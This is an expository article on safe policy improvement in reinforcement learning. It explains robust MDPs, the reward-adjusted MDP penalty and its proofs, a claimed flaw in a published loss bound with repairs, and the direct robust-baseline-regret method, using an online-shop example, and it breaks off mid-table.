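# Robust policy improvement and the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP)

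## Model error, baseline policies and what "safe" means here

Robust policy improvement is the problem, in reinforcement learning and operations research, of using only past records to replace a decision rule already in use with a better one, with a guarantee that the replacement will do no worse. Companies, hospitals and investors often have a log of what their current strategy did and what followed. An analyst can fit a model to the log and compute the strategy that is best in the model. But the model is somewhat wrong, nobody knows exactly where, and the manager who has to approve the change will want some assurance before anyone tries the new strategy on a real customer or patient.

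*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed four algorithms for this problem. The simplest, the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), subtracts a penalty for model error from the reward. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) developed the idea of directly optimising the worst-case improvement over the current strategy. It proved that doing this exactly is computationally intractable in general, and gave an approximate algorithm.

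### A shop, its customers and its log

Both papers describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. For example, each week an online shop observes a customer's state (browsing, buying regularly or lapsed), chooses an action (some offer) and earns a reward (that week's profit). The customer then moves to a new state. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of moving to each state depend only on the present state and the offer, not on anything earlier.

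The reward r(x,a) for taking action a in state x lies between −Rmax and Rmax, and P(x′|x,a) is the probability that the next state is x′. The starting distribution p₀ gives the initial mix of customers. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later profit count for less.

A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each state. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

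ρ(π,P) = E[ r(x₀,a₀) + γ r(x₁,a₁) + γ² r(x₂,a₂) + … ]

With γ = 0.9, a steady profit of 1 a week has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general the sum of the weights is 1/(1−γ), often called the effective horizon, so every return lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ). The value function v(x) is the return from a single starting state x, and it obeys a recursion:

v(x) = Σₐ π(a|x) [ r(x,a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′|x,a) v(x′) ]

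The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the customer's next state. An error in one transition probability therefore changes the value of the state the customer is leaving, and in turn the value of every state that leads there.

If the shop knew P, it could use standard algorithms to find the policy with the highest return. It has only the log, so it estimates P with P̂, the frequencies with which customers moved from state to state after each offer. The estimated model is the MDP with P̂ in place of P. Both papers take the reward function as known, so all the error is in the transitions, and both state that errors in the reward are easy to add.

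### Safe compared with what?

The rule that the shop follows today is the baseline policy, π_B. Petrik and colleagues call a policy π safe if its true return is at least the baseline's:

ρ(π,P) ≥ ρ(π_B,P)

This sense of "safe" is narrow. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a safe policy is often one that avoids dangerous states, but the inequality above doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a hospital's current protocol harms one patient in a hundred. A new protocol that harms two in a hundred is still safe in this sense if the reward function gives enough credit for shorter stays. To rule that out, the hospital has to include the harm in the reward or add a separate constraint.

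Safety is also judged on the return averaged over the starting distribution. The shop's new policy may do worse than the old one with lapsed customers and still be safe, as long as it gains enough from browsing customers to make up for the loss. Safety is relative to the baseline, so a policy that slightly improves on a terrible baseline is safe even if it still performs terribly. The baseline itself is always safe, which means an algorithm can meet the requirement by never changing anything. The hard part is finding a safe policy that is better than the baseline.

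The two papers differ in what they assume about the baseline. Chow and colleagues assume that its true return is known, arguing that a log produced by the baseline is usually large enough to estimate it well. The direct method, sketched at the end of their paper and developed in the 2016 paper, needs only the baseline policy.

### Why the best policy in the model can lose to the baseline

The obvious procedure is to solve the estimated model as if it were correct. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, described this as the practice of the time and warned that ignoring estimation errors can seriously degrade performance. Maximising over the errors causes more of the damage than the errors themselves do.

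Suppose a shop's baseline policy gives browsing customers free delivery, which turns 70% of them into regular buyers, and the log has a thousand such cases. The shop has also tried ten other offers, which cost the same as free delivery, on five browsing customers each. Each of these offers actually works half the time. The chance that a given one works on at least four of its five customers is 6/32, or about 19%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 87%. When this happens, the estimated model contains an offer with a success rate of 80% or 100%, and the policy that is optimal in that model replaces free delivery with an offer that works half the time.

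Each of the eleven estimates is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces bias because that estimate is likely to be too high by chance. Chance errors are largest where there is little data. With a hundred trials of each offer, the same mistake would almost never happen.

This is worse with logs from a working business than with data from a designed experiment. The baseline produced the logs, so they contain many records of the actions it favours and few of the alternatives. Any policy that differs from the baseline therefore relies on the model's least reliable estimates. Errors also spread between states, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that follow it. If an offer to lapsed customers happened to succeed all three times it was tried, the lapsed state gets a high estimated value, and so does any action that makes customers lapse. In simulations by Chow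 and colleagues, the policy that was optimal in the estimated model did significantly worse than the baseline when samples were few.

### A bound on the damage, and why it is not enough

To say anything general one needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The papers use the L1 distance between the true and the estimated next-state probabilities, which is the sum of the absolute differences. If an offer truly works half the time and the log shows 80%, the distance is |0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5| = 0.6. The largest possible distance is 2. The error function e(x,a) is an upper bound on this distance for action a in state x, and the central assumption of both papers is that the bound holds in every state for every action. The error function is small for free delivery, with its thousand records, and large for an offer tried five times. (The formula that turns the number of records into a value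 of e belongs with the question of how much data the guarantees need.)

From the error function follows a limit on how badly the naive policy, the one that is optimal in the estimated model, can do. Write e_max for the largest value of e over all states and actions. In any one week, an L1 error of at most e_max shifts the expected value of the next state by at most e_max times the largest possible value, Rmax/(1−γ), and the shift counts with weight γ. The same error can recur every week, and the weekly weights add up to 1/(1−γ). So for any policy, the return in the estimated model and the true return differ by at most

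G = γ Rmax e_max / (1−γ)²

Now take the policy that is truly best. Its return in the estimated model is at most G below its true return. The naive policy has at least as high a return in that model, by construction. Its own true return is then at most G lower again. Altogether the naive policy falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2G, which is the bound in both papers:

loss ≤ 2γ Rmax e_max / (1−γ)²

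Results of this type are called simulation lemmas, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives one with the same quadratic dependence on the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and e_max = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 18, when the best and worst conceivable returns are only 20 apart. The bound becomes vacuous once e_max reaches (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 for γ = 0.99, where misplacing about half a percentage point of probability is enough to reach it. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) traces this looseness to how the usual derivations let probability errors compound, and derives a tight bound that grows sublinearly with the error.

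A tighter constant would not turn the bound into a safety guarantee, though, because the bound limits the naive policy's distance from the best policy, not from the shop's baseline. If the baseline is 5 short of the best achievable return and the naive policy may be up to 18 short, switching could lower the return by up to 13. The bound would rule out a loss only if the baseline were at least 18 short of the best, but a rule that a firm has used for years is often reasonably good.

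A second weakness of e_max is that it is a maximum over all state-action pairs, including those that no sensible policy would use. If the shop has never made a particular offer to one kind of customer, the log has no data on that pair and e_max rises to 2. For any realistic discount factor, the bound is then vacuous, however good the rest of the log is. In the bounds of the better methods, an error counts only to the extent that particular policies visit the state-action pair where it occurs.

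### The uncertainty set and the robust MDP

The error function also defines a collection of models. The uncertainty set Ξ contains every transition model ξ that stays within the error function's distance of the estimate:

‖ξ(·|x,a) − P̂(·|x,a)‖₁ ≤ e(x,a) for every state x and action a

If the assumption about the error function is right, the true model is somewhere in this set. The robust MDP is the problem of finding the policy whose worst return over the set is as high as possible:

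maximise over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π,ξ)

Since the true model is one of the candidates, a policy's worst-case return over the candidates is a lower bound on its true return. The analyst can compute this bound without knowing which model is true. Researchers usually present the problem as a game in which an adversary called "nature" picks the model after seeing the policy. The adversary is a way to describe taking the minimum over the candidate models, and does not imply that the real environment is hostile.

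The constraint applies to each state-action pair separately. The worst case for free delivery to browsing customers puts no restriction on the worst case for a discount to lapsed ones, a property called rectangularity. Its advantage is computational, because the minimum splits into one small problem per pair:

v(x) = maxₐ [ r(x,a) + γ min over ξ of Σₓ′ ξ(x′|x,a) v(x′) ]

With an L1 constraint, the worst model moves a probability of e(x,a)/2 from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. In the shop, let e be 0.1 for free delivery and 1 for each offer tried only five times, which is wide enough to cover every possible fluke in five trials. An offer that worked on four of five customers then has a worst-case success rate of 30%, and one that worked on all five has 50%. Free delivery has about 65%, so the robust policy keeps it.

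*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. The best policy may also have to remember the whole history, since early transitions can reveal which model is true.

Rectangularity also makes the lower bound on the return pessimistic. In the worst-case model, every estimate along the policy's path is wrong in the harmful direction at once. Sampling errors for different offers are largely independent, so in practice some will make the policy look better than it is and others will make it look worse. A bound that ignores this can be far below the true return.

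Robust MDPs predate the two papers by decades. Grand-Clément traces them to work by Satia and Lave in 1973, and they took their modern form in two 2005 articles. Iyengar (2005) showed that the main theory of ordinary MDPs carries over when the uncertainty set is rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started, like Iyengar, from the observation that optimal policies may be very sensitive to transition probabilities that are hard to estimate. In an earlier conference version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, they reported that robustness requires practically no extra computation for well-chosen sets.

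This earlier work had no baseline. A robust policy has the highest worst-case return available, but that return may still be lower than what the shop earns today. Chow and colleagues single out the existence of a reasonable baseline as the difference between their problem and standard robust control.

### Guarantees that always hold, and guarantees that hold with probability 1−δ

The proofs treat the assumption about the error function as certain, so the true model is in the uncertainty set and the new policy is safe. Chow and colleagues say they do this to simplify the analysis, and that in many practical cases the bound holds only with high probability.

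The stronger reading is sometimes fair, because an error function can come from knowledge of the domain. Petrik and colleagues give the example of a battery operator who trades on the energy market. The physics of charging is well understood, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the prices, so an engineer might state an error bound for the battery without using any sample.

An unlucky log can mislead about any offer, so a set built from a log can only be made to contain the true model with probability at least 1−δ, for all pairs at once, where δ is a small number the analyst chooses, such as 0.05. The robust policy's guarantee therefore also holds with probability at least 1−δ. Grand-Clément gives the general result as an exercise: the robust policy's true return reaches its computed floor with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. The probability can be higher because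 the floor can hold even when the true model is slightly outside the set.

The probability is over the random collection of the log. If many shops in identical circumstances each collected a log and followed the procedure, at least 95% of them would end up with a safe policy. This shop has only one log and cannot tell whether it is among the unlucky ones. If it is, the theorem does not limit how far the new policy may fall below the baseline. The failure probability δ also does not cover the chance that customers have changed since the log was made, or that the three states leave out something that matters, because the calculation assumes the records are samples from the same MDP in which the shop will use the new policy.

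## How a penalty on reward gives a lower bound on true return

To use the robust MDP, the shop has to work out a worst case for every state and action each time it updates its values. The reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP) replaces these calculations with a fixed penalty. The shop keeps its estimated model, lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong, and solves the result as an ordinary MDP. A policy's return in this altered model is a lower bound on its true return. This bound is below the robust MDP's, sometimes by a lot, and the lower it is, the harder it is to show that a new policy is better than the baseline.

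### The algorithm

Chow and colleagues define the adjusted reward as

r̂(x,a) = r(x,a) − [γRmax/(1−γ)] · e(x,a)

The penalty is the largest amount by which one week's model error can make the estimated return exceed the true return. The derivation is the same as for G, the bound on the gap between estimated and true returns, except that it uses the state-action pair's error e(x,a) instead of e_max.

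With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the penalty is nine times the error. Free delivery to browsing customers has an error of 0.1, so its weekly reward is reduced by 0.9. An offer with five trials has an error of 1 and a penalty of 9, nine times the largest possible weekly profit. An offer the shop has never made has an error of 2 and a penalty of 18.

The rest of the algorithm is short:

1. Replace r by r̂ and leave everything else in the estimated model as it is.
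2. Find the policy π₀ with the highest return in this model, and call that return ρ₀.
3. If ρ₀ is greater than the baseline's return, adopt π₀. Otherwise keep the baseline.

The comparison in step 3 is the acceptance test. The penalty depends neither on the policy nor on the values of the states, so the shop computes it once and can then use any standard solver, such as value iteration, which applies the recursion for v(x) repeatedly until the values settle. According to Chow and colleagues, with |X| states and |A| actions, value iteration takes on the order of |A||X|²/(1−γ) operations for RaMDP, against |A||X|³ log|X|/(1−γ) for the robust MDP. With a thousand states, the second figure is several thousand times the first.

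### How high the acceptance test sets the bar

A policy pays the charge every week, so the charges add up along its path. Let ē(π) be the average of the error function over the states and actions that π goes through in the estimated model, with later weeks counting less. Then

return in RaMDP = return in the estimated model − [γRmax/(1−γ)²] · ē(π)

The multiplier is the one in G, but here it multiplies an average over one policy's path, where G had the largest error anywhere.

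The multiplier is still large. At γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1 it is 90, so a policy with an average error of 0.05 must beat the baseline by more than 4.5 in the estimated model to pass the test. All returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy with an average error above 0.22 can pass, however bad the baseline is. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.02.

The baseline itself would usually fail the test, because its return in RaMDP is its estimated return minus a penalty. A candidate therefore has to beat the baseline by a margin that grows with the candidate's uncertainty. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) reports that the test failed every time in its experiments.

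The two original papers disagree about what stands on the other side of the comparison. Chow and colleagues, who take the baseline's true return as known, use the test

ρ₀ > ρ(π_B, P)

If the shop's estimate of its current policy's return is correct, this is the least strict test that still guarantees safety for a candidate with floor ρ₀. If the estimate is too low, the theorem no longer guarantees safety, and a worse policy can pass.

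Petrik and colleagues drop the assumption. They compare the candidate with the highest return that the baseline could have in any model in the uncertainty set:

ρ₀ > max over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ)

The true model is in the set, so this maximum is at least the baseline's true return, and a candidate that beats the maximum beats the baseline. This test is stricter. It sets a pessimistic figure for the new policy against an optimistic figure for the old one, and uncertainty about the baseline now counts against the candidate too. (Judging both policies in the same model avoids this, at a price in computation.)

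### The proof

For every policy π and every model ξ in the uncertainty set, the return of π in RaMDP is no higher than its return in ξ. The proof uses three elementary facts.

Fix a policy. Write r_π(x) and e_π(x) for the reward and the error function in state x, averaged over the actions that π takes there, and let k stand for γRmax/(1−γ). Let v be the vector of state values under π in the model ξ, with ordinary rewards. Let w be the vector of state values under π in RaMDP. Each obeys its own recursion:

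v = r_π + γ ξ_π v

w = r_π − k e_π + γ P̂_π w

Here ξ_π and P̂_π are the matrices of next-state probabilities when the shop follows π. Subtract the second line from the first, then add and subtract γ P̂_π v:

v − w = k e_π + γ (ξ_π − P̂_π) v + γ P̂_π (v − w)

The difference v − w appears on both sides. Solving for it gives the value difference identity:

v − w = (I − γ P̂_π)⁻¹ [ k e_π + γ (ξ_π − P̂_π) v ]

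The bracketed term is the gap that arises in a single week. It is RaMDP's penalty plus the effect of replacing the estimated probabilities with those in ξ.

The second fact, Hölder's inequality, limits that effect. It bounds a weighted sum of numbers by the sum of the absolute weights times the largest absolute number. The weights here are the differences between two sets of next-state probabilities, and their absolute values add up to at most e_π(x) because ξ is in the uncertainty set. The numbers are the entries of v, which are a policy's returns under ordinary rewards, so none of them exceeds Rmax/(1−γ) in size. The effect is therefore at most γ · e_π(x) · Rmax/(1−γ), which equals the penalty, k e_π(x). Since changing the probabilities can't do more harm than this, no entry of the bracket is negative.

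It remains to carry this from one week to all of them. The inverse matrix is the sum of a series:

(I − γ P̂_π)⁻¹ = I + γ P̂_π + γ² P̂_π² + …

Every term contains only probabilities and powers of γ, so no entry is negative. Multiplying a non-negative vector by a non-negative matrix gives a non-negative vector. So v ≥ w in every state, and averaging over the starting distribution turns this into a statement about returns. ∎

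Nothing in the argument singles out ξ, so it applies to the worst model in the set as well as to the true one. This gives a chain:

return in RaMDP ≤ worst-case return over Ξ ≤ true return

If the candidate passes the acceptance test, its true return is at least ρ₀, which is above the baseline's return. If it fails, the shop keeps the baseline, which is safe by definition.

The inequality holds for all policies at once, so the lower bound is still valid for the policy the shop picks, even if it picks the one with the highest bound. The shop therefore avoids the problem described earlier, where the best-looking of eleven offers looked best by luck.

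### The same idea with a smaller charge

The chain puts the robust MDP's floor above RaMDP's for every policy. Whenever RaMDP's candidate passes a given acceptance test, the robust MDP's candidate passes too, and the reverse can fail. (The ordering concerns the guarantees. In a particular true model, the policy with the higher floor may still earn less.)

The distance between the two floors has a simple source. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, proved that a robust MDP with a separate error bound for each state-action pair is itself an ordinary MDP with a charge on the reward. For the L1 distance, the charge is

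γ · e(x,a) · ½ (highest state value − lowest state value)

RaMDP uses Rmax/(1−γ) in place of half the spread of v, and the proof above shows where this introduces slack. The differences between two probability distributions sum to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every entry of v doesn't change the sum weighted by those differences. The best constant is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, which reduces the factor in Hölder's inequality to half the spread.

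Half the spread reaches Rmax/(1−γ) only if one state earns the maximum reward for ever and another earns the minimum for ever. Chow and colleagues give a similar reason for expecting RaMDP to be too cautious. The adjustment, they write, supposes that a state of the highest conceivable value exists and that every other state can reach it, which is rarely true. (Kumar and colleagues assume errors small enough that every change within the bound still leaves proper probabilities. With larger errors their formula can overstate the robust charge, and RaMDP's excess is then larger still.)

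The result also weakens the speed argument for RaMDP. A robust solver has to update its penalty whenever the values change, but that takes little more than finding the highest and lowest entries of v. Kumar and colleagues show that robust MDPs of this kind take as long to solve as ordinary ones, up to logarithmic factors. Most of the several-thousand-fold speed gap from 2015 is gone. RaMDP still has the smaller advantage that its penalty goes into the reward function before planning starts, so it works with software written for ordinary MDPs.

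### A worked example

In this example, γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1, and s is the state of a shop's regular customer. The shop's current offer, b, earns 0.5 a week and keeps the customer in s, so its return is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The shop knows this exactly, so b has no error. A new offer, a, earns 0.8 a week and has error e. In the log, every customer who received a also stayed in s. In the only other state, d, the customer is in a dispute that costs the shop 1 a week forever, so d has a value of −10.

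In the estimated model, a never leads to d and returns 8. RaMDP takes 9e off the reward each week:

value of a in RaMDP = (0.8 − 9e)/0.1 = 8 − 90e

This exceeds 5 when e is below 0.3/9, or about 0.033.

In the robust MDP, the worst model moves a probability of e/2 from s to d. The value then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.9 [(1 − e/2) v − 10 · e/2], which gives

value of a in the robust MDP = (0.8 − 4.5e)/(0.1 + 0.45e)

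This exceeds 5 when e is below 0.3/6.75, or about 0.044. Kumar and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold more quickly. When the two offers tie, s has a value of 5 and d a value of −10, so half the spread is 7.5. The robust penalty is therefore 0.9 · 7.5 · e = 6.75e, compared with 9e for RaMDP. In either case, the penalty has to stay below a's weekly advantage of 0.3 over b.

| Error e | Value of a in RaMDP | Value of a in the robust MDP |
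|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 6.2 | 6.51 |
| 0.04 | 4.4 | 5.25 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 2.41 |
| 0.3 | −19 | −2.34 |
| 2 | −172 | −8.2 |

An error of 0.04 means that at most 2% of the customers who get offer *a* fall into a dispute each week. At that rate, the new offer still beats the old one. The robust MDP accepts the new offer up to a rate of 2.2%, because up to that point it beats the old offer in every model consistent with the log. RaMDP accepts it only up to 1.7%, so between 1.7% and 2.2% RaMDP rejects the new offer even though it is better in every consistent model.

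The stricter test from 2016 changes both thresholds. Suppose the shop is also unsure about b, with an error of 0.05, and that a customer could also end up in a state that earns 1 a week for ever. In the most optimistic model, b now returns 5.92. Although the new offer, a, is unchanged, RaMDP now accepts it only if the error for a is below 0.023, and the robust MDP only if that error is below 0.029.

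The shop can remove part of RaMDP's excess penalty by shifting its rewards, because the penalty depends on Rmax, and Rmax depends on where the shop puts its zero. If weekly profit always lies between 0 and 1, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the return of every policy, including the baseline, by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But Rmax falls from 1 to 0.5, which halves the penalty. In the example with a and b, rewards run from −1 to 0.8, so centring them lowers Rmax from 1 to 0.9 and raises RaMDP's threshold from 0.033 to 0.037. The shift doesn't help the robust MDP, which depends only on differences between values.

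In the bottom rows of the table, the RaMDP value of offer a is −19 when the error is 0.3 and −172 when the shop has no data. These lower bounds are valid but useless, because no policy can earn less than −10 in this problem. They do no harm here, since a value of −10 would lead to the same decision. But they matter for the second guarantee in the two papers, which concerns how much the shop loses by being careful.

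### How much a cautious method can lose

A method that never changes the policy is also safe, so the papers bound the loss as well. The loss is the gap between the return of the truly best policy and that of the policy the algorithm outputs.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) helps show what such a bound should look like. It splits the loss of a policy learned from a log into three parts: errors along the learned policy's path, errors along the truly best policy's path, and the solver's error. The first part contains the selection effect from the example of the eleven offers, which the paper calls spurious correlation. The second part avoids this effect because the truly best policy does not depend on the log. A large enough penalty makes the first part zero or negative, and an exact solver removes the third. The remaining loss comes from the shop's ignorance about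 the states and actions that the best policy would use.

The bound that Chow and colleagues print for RaMDP has this form:

loss ≤ the smaller of [2γRmax/(1−γ)²] · ē* and the baseline's own loss

Here ē* is the average of the error function over the truly best policy's occupancy, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state under the true model. The factor of 2 arises because the model may understate the best policy's return by the full error, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. Petrik and colleagues give the same bound with one more term, the corresponding average for the baseline, because their test compares the candidate with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's return.

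This bound is false as printed, and its proof has a gap. If it held, it would be a large improvement on the bound for the naive policy, which guarantees nothing if even one offer anywhere is untried.

The gap in the proof is in its use of Hölder's inequality. To get an average over the true model's occupancy, the proof applies the value difference identity the other way round, with the inverse matrix built from the true probabilities. The bracket then contains (P_π − P̂_π) w, where w is RaMDP's values instead of the ordinary ones. The proof bounds w by Rmax/(1−γ) as well, but w includes the penalties and can exceed that bound in magnitude, falling as low as −190 at γ = 0.9.

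A small case, which comes from neither paper, shows that the gap matters. Let γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1 again.

- In the starting state, the baseline loses 0.3 a week and stays there. The shop knows this exactly, so the baseline returns −3.
- An alternative action, a, earns nothing and in truth always takes the customer to an end state where nothing more is earned or lost. Its true return is 0, which makes it the best policy.
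- The estimated model gives a 95% chance of reaching the end state and a 5% chance of reaching a side state, L. The L1 distance from the truth is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, and the error function has exactly this value for a.
- In L, rewards are zero and customers appear to stay for ever, but the shop has little data about it, and its error is 1.

RaMDP charges 9 a week in L, for ever, which gives L a value of −90. Action a pays its own charge of 0.9 and has a 5% chance of landing in L a week later:

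value of a in RaMDP = −0.9 + 0.9 · 0.05 · (−90) = −4.95

This is below −3, so RaMDP keeps the baseline and the shop loses 3. But in the true model, the best policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the starting state, where the error is 0.1, and the rest in the end state, where the error is zero. So ē* is 0.01, the multiplier is 180, and the printed bound limits the loss to 1.8.

The 2016 version fails on the same case because the baseline has no error, so the extra term and the stricter test change nothing. The failure also doesn't require an impossible transition in the estimated model. Suppose that a does lead to L, and customers do stay there, but only one time in a thousand, and that one of the twenty customers in the log went there. The error of 0.1 still covers the difference, RaMDP still rejects a, and the printed bound rises only to 1.96. With no data about L, the value of a drops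 to −9, and RaMDP would keep a baseline that returns −8.9. If a never actually leads to L, this loses 8.9, while the printed bound still allows a loss of only 1.8.

None of this affects safety. The papers' main proof of safety relies on the same faulty step, but both papers also prove separately that RaMDP's return is below the worst-case return over the uncertainty set. That proof uses the identity in the valid direction, as above, and it implies safety. The shop in the example makes less money than it could have, but it does no worse than before.

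### Two repairs

One way to get a valid bound is to keep the sound direction of the identity and accept the occupancy that comes with it. Put the true model in place of ξ. The effect of the wrong probabilities is at most k e_π in either direction, so the bracket is at most 2k e_π, and the inverse matrix adds it up along the path in the estimated model. For the truly best policy this gives

loss ≤ the smaller of [2γRmax/(1−γ)²] · ê* and the baseline's own loss

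where ê* is the average error over the best policy's occupancy in the estimated model. (Under the test from 2016, the same kind of term for the baseline comes on top.) In the example, the estimated model has the best policy spending a share of 0.045 of its time in L, so ê* is 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.045 · 1 = 0.055. The first term comes to 9.9. The smaller of the two is then 3, which is what the shop lost.

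An appendix by Chow and colleagues contains a looser version of this bound. It uses the maximum over all policies instead of the value for the best policy, and it adds a term for solvers that stop before they find the exact optimum. The maximum is useful in practice because the shop can compute it from the log alone, by solving the estimated model with the error function as the reward. The shop can't compute ê* because it doesn't know which policy is best.

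The corrected bound is weaker because good data on what the best policy really does are not enough, as they would be under the printed version. The best policy must also avoid states and actions with poor data when it is run in the estimated model, and a few stray records can make it reach them in that model.

The other repair changes the algorithm so that no value falls below the lowest possible return. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* subtracts a penalty at every step, like RaMDP, and then applies this cutoff. With the cutoff, its bound on the loss uses the best policy's path in the true model. RaMDP can do the same by raising any state-action value below −Rmax/(1−γ) to −Rmax/(1−γ). All values then stay within the range that Hölder's inequality requires, the lower bound remains valid because no real return is below the cutoff, and the bound on the loss holds as Chow and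 colleagues printed it. This adds one comparison per state-action pair to each round of value iteration.

In the example, the value of L rises from −90 to −10, and action a is now worth −0.9 − 0.45 = −1.35. This is higher than −3, so the shop adopts a and loses nothing.

The robust MDP does not have this problem, because each of its values is a return that some real model would produce. Even if the worst model can send customers from both the starting state and L to a state that loses 1 a week forever, the robust MDP's value for a is −0.82, and it accepts the change. Its published bound on the loss is identical to RaMDP's, but has a sound proof. Chow and colleagues remark that their theorems show no advantage for the robust MDP over RaMDP in either safety or the bound on the loss, and they justify its extra computation only by its higher acceptance rate. Once the error in RaMDP's proof is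 corrected, the robust MDP also has the better bound.

Most later methods build in a lower bound. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) introduces learning from a fixed log through the lower-confidence-bound rule, which ranks each action by its estimated reward minus a margin for error. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) uses the MDP version of this rule as its standard of comparison. That version subtracts from each reward a penalty that shrinks as the number of records grows, and it assigns the lowest possible value to state-action pairs that never occur in the data. The penalty's multiplier is chosen by hand for performance, so the guarantee is lost. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that a common rule in model-free methods amounts to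 a robust MDP. The rule treats any pair missing from the data as if it led to a state with the lowest reward forever.

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) studies policies that are penalised for departing from a reference policy, and designs its penalties so that values stay within the possible range. It interprets the learned policy as the best one for the true transition probabilities under a somewhat lower reward. RaMDP with the cut has the same property. Its values are exact values in the true model, with the reward lowered by between zero and twice the penalty. The loss therefore depends only on where the best policy leads in the true model.

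The cut does not help in the example of the regular customer and the two offers, because the values near the threshold are about 5, far above −10. RaMDP still rejects the new offer once its error passes 0.033. This part of RaMDP's caution comes from the size of the penalty, and only a smaller penalty, such as the robust MDP's, can reduce it.

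## Optimising the improvement over the baseline directly

A smaller penalty raises the lower bound on the new policy's return, but the 2016 acceptance test is cautious for another reason. It evaluates the new policy in its worst model and the baseline in its best one, although only one model can be true. If customers are less loyal than they appear in the log, both policies do worse. The test counts this loss only against the new policy, so it rejects some changes that are certain to help. Petrik and colleagues proposed comparing the two policies within each model and choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline.

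### One model for both policies

The problem is to

maximise over π the minimum over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ]

with the same ξ in both returns. Put differently, the shop looks for the largest number ζ such that some policy beats the baseline by at least ζ in every model in the uncertainty set. A policy's robust baseline regret is the same minimum with the sign reversed, the most by which the policy can fall short of the baseline in any one model. Minimising this regret and maximising the guaranteed improvement are the same thing.

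Any solution is safe. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the best guaranteed improvement can't be negative. A policy that attains it is at least as good as the baseline in every model in the set, including the true one, so the shop needs no acceptance test. If no policy guarantees an improvement, the maximum is zero and the baseline is itself a solution.

For any policy π, the objective is related to the 2016 test by

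min over ξ of [ ρ(π,ξ) − ρ(π_B,ξ) ] ≥ min over ξ of ρ(π,ξ) − max over ξ of ρ(π_B,ξ)

The test accepts π only if the right-hand side is positive, so every policy that passes has a guaranteed improvement here too. (RaMDP replaces the first term on the right with an even lower number, which makes it a looser approximation of the same problem.) The gap between the two sides is easiest to see when π is the baseline. The left-hand side is then zero, while the right-hand side is minus the full width of the range of the baseline's possible returns, so the baseline fails the test whenever its return is uncertain.

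### An improvement that separate tests reject

Petrik and colleagues give an example that fits the shop. When a new customer signs up, the shop sends one of two confirmation messages. The baseline's message earns nothing, and the other carries an advertisement that earns 1. After either message, the customer reaches the renewal stage, where both policies make the same offer. The shop knows almost nothing about how customers respond to that offer. A good response adds 10 to the return, and a bad one subtracts 10.

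| | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Improvement | 1 | 1 |

The new policy's return is exactly 1 higher than the baseline's in both models and in every model between them. The 2016 test rejects the new policy because its worst-case return is −9, while the baseline's best-case return is 10. The direct problem accepts it, with a guaranteed improvement of 1.

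With enough data, the separate test would accept the change. Suppose the log shows good responses half the time, with an error of e. The baseline's return then lies between −10e and 10e, and the new policy's worst case is 1 − 10e, so the test accepts the change once e is below 0.05. If the shop knew that the baseline's true return was 0, as the 2015 version of the test assumes, it could accept the change once e was below 0.1. The direct problem needs no data about renewals, because they affect both policies in the same way.

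The rejected improvement can also be large. With no data on renewals, the separate test would reject an advertisement worth 19. Replacing the 10s with larger numbers increases the forgone gain without limit, which is why the paper says that the robust MDP can do worse than the direct method by an arbitrarily large margin.

The direct method is not always better than the 2015 test. Suppose a new policy returns 3 in every model, while the baseline returns 2 in some models and 4 in others, and the shop knows from its accounts that the baseline earns 2. The 2015 test accepts the new policy because 3 is more than 2. The direct method rejects it because it still counts the models in which the baseline earns 4. The shop could delete those models from the uncertainty set, but that would tie together the transitions of different states, so the set would no longer be rectangular.

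### Why the solution may have to be random

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and so does a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The direct problem may not. In the paper's example, which has no discounting, the shop chooses between two offers:

- Offer 1 either ends with a profit of 1 or brings the customer to a further stage, where the shop can take a profit of 2 or of 3. The shop doesn't know how likely the further stage is.
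- Offer 2 always ends with a profit of 2.

The baseline makes offer 1 and, at the further stage, takes the 2. Taking the 3 is an obvious correction.

| Policy | Customer reaches the further stage | Customer does not | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
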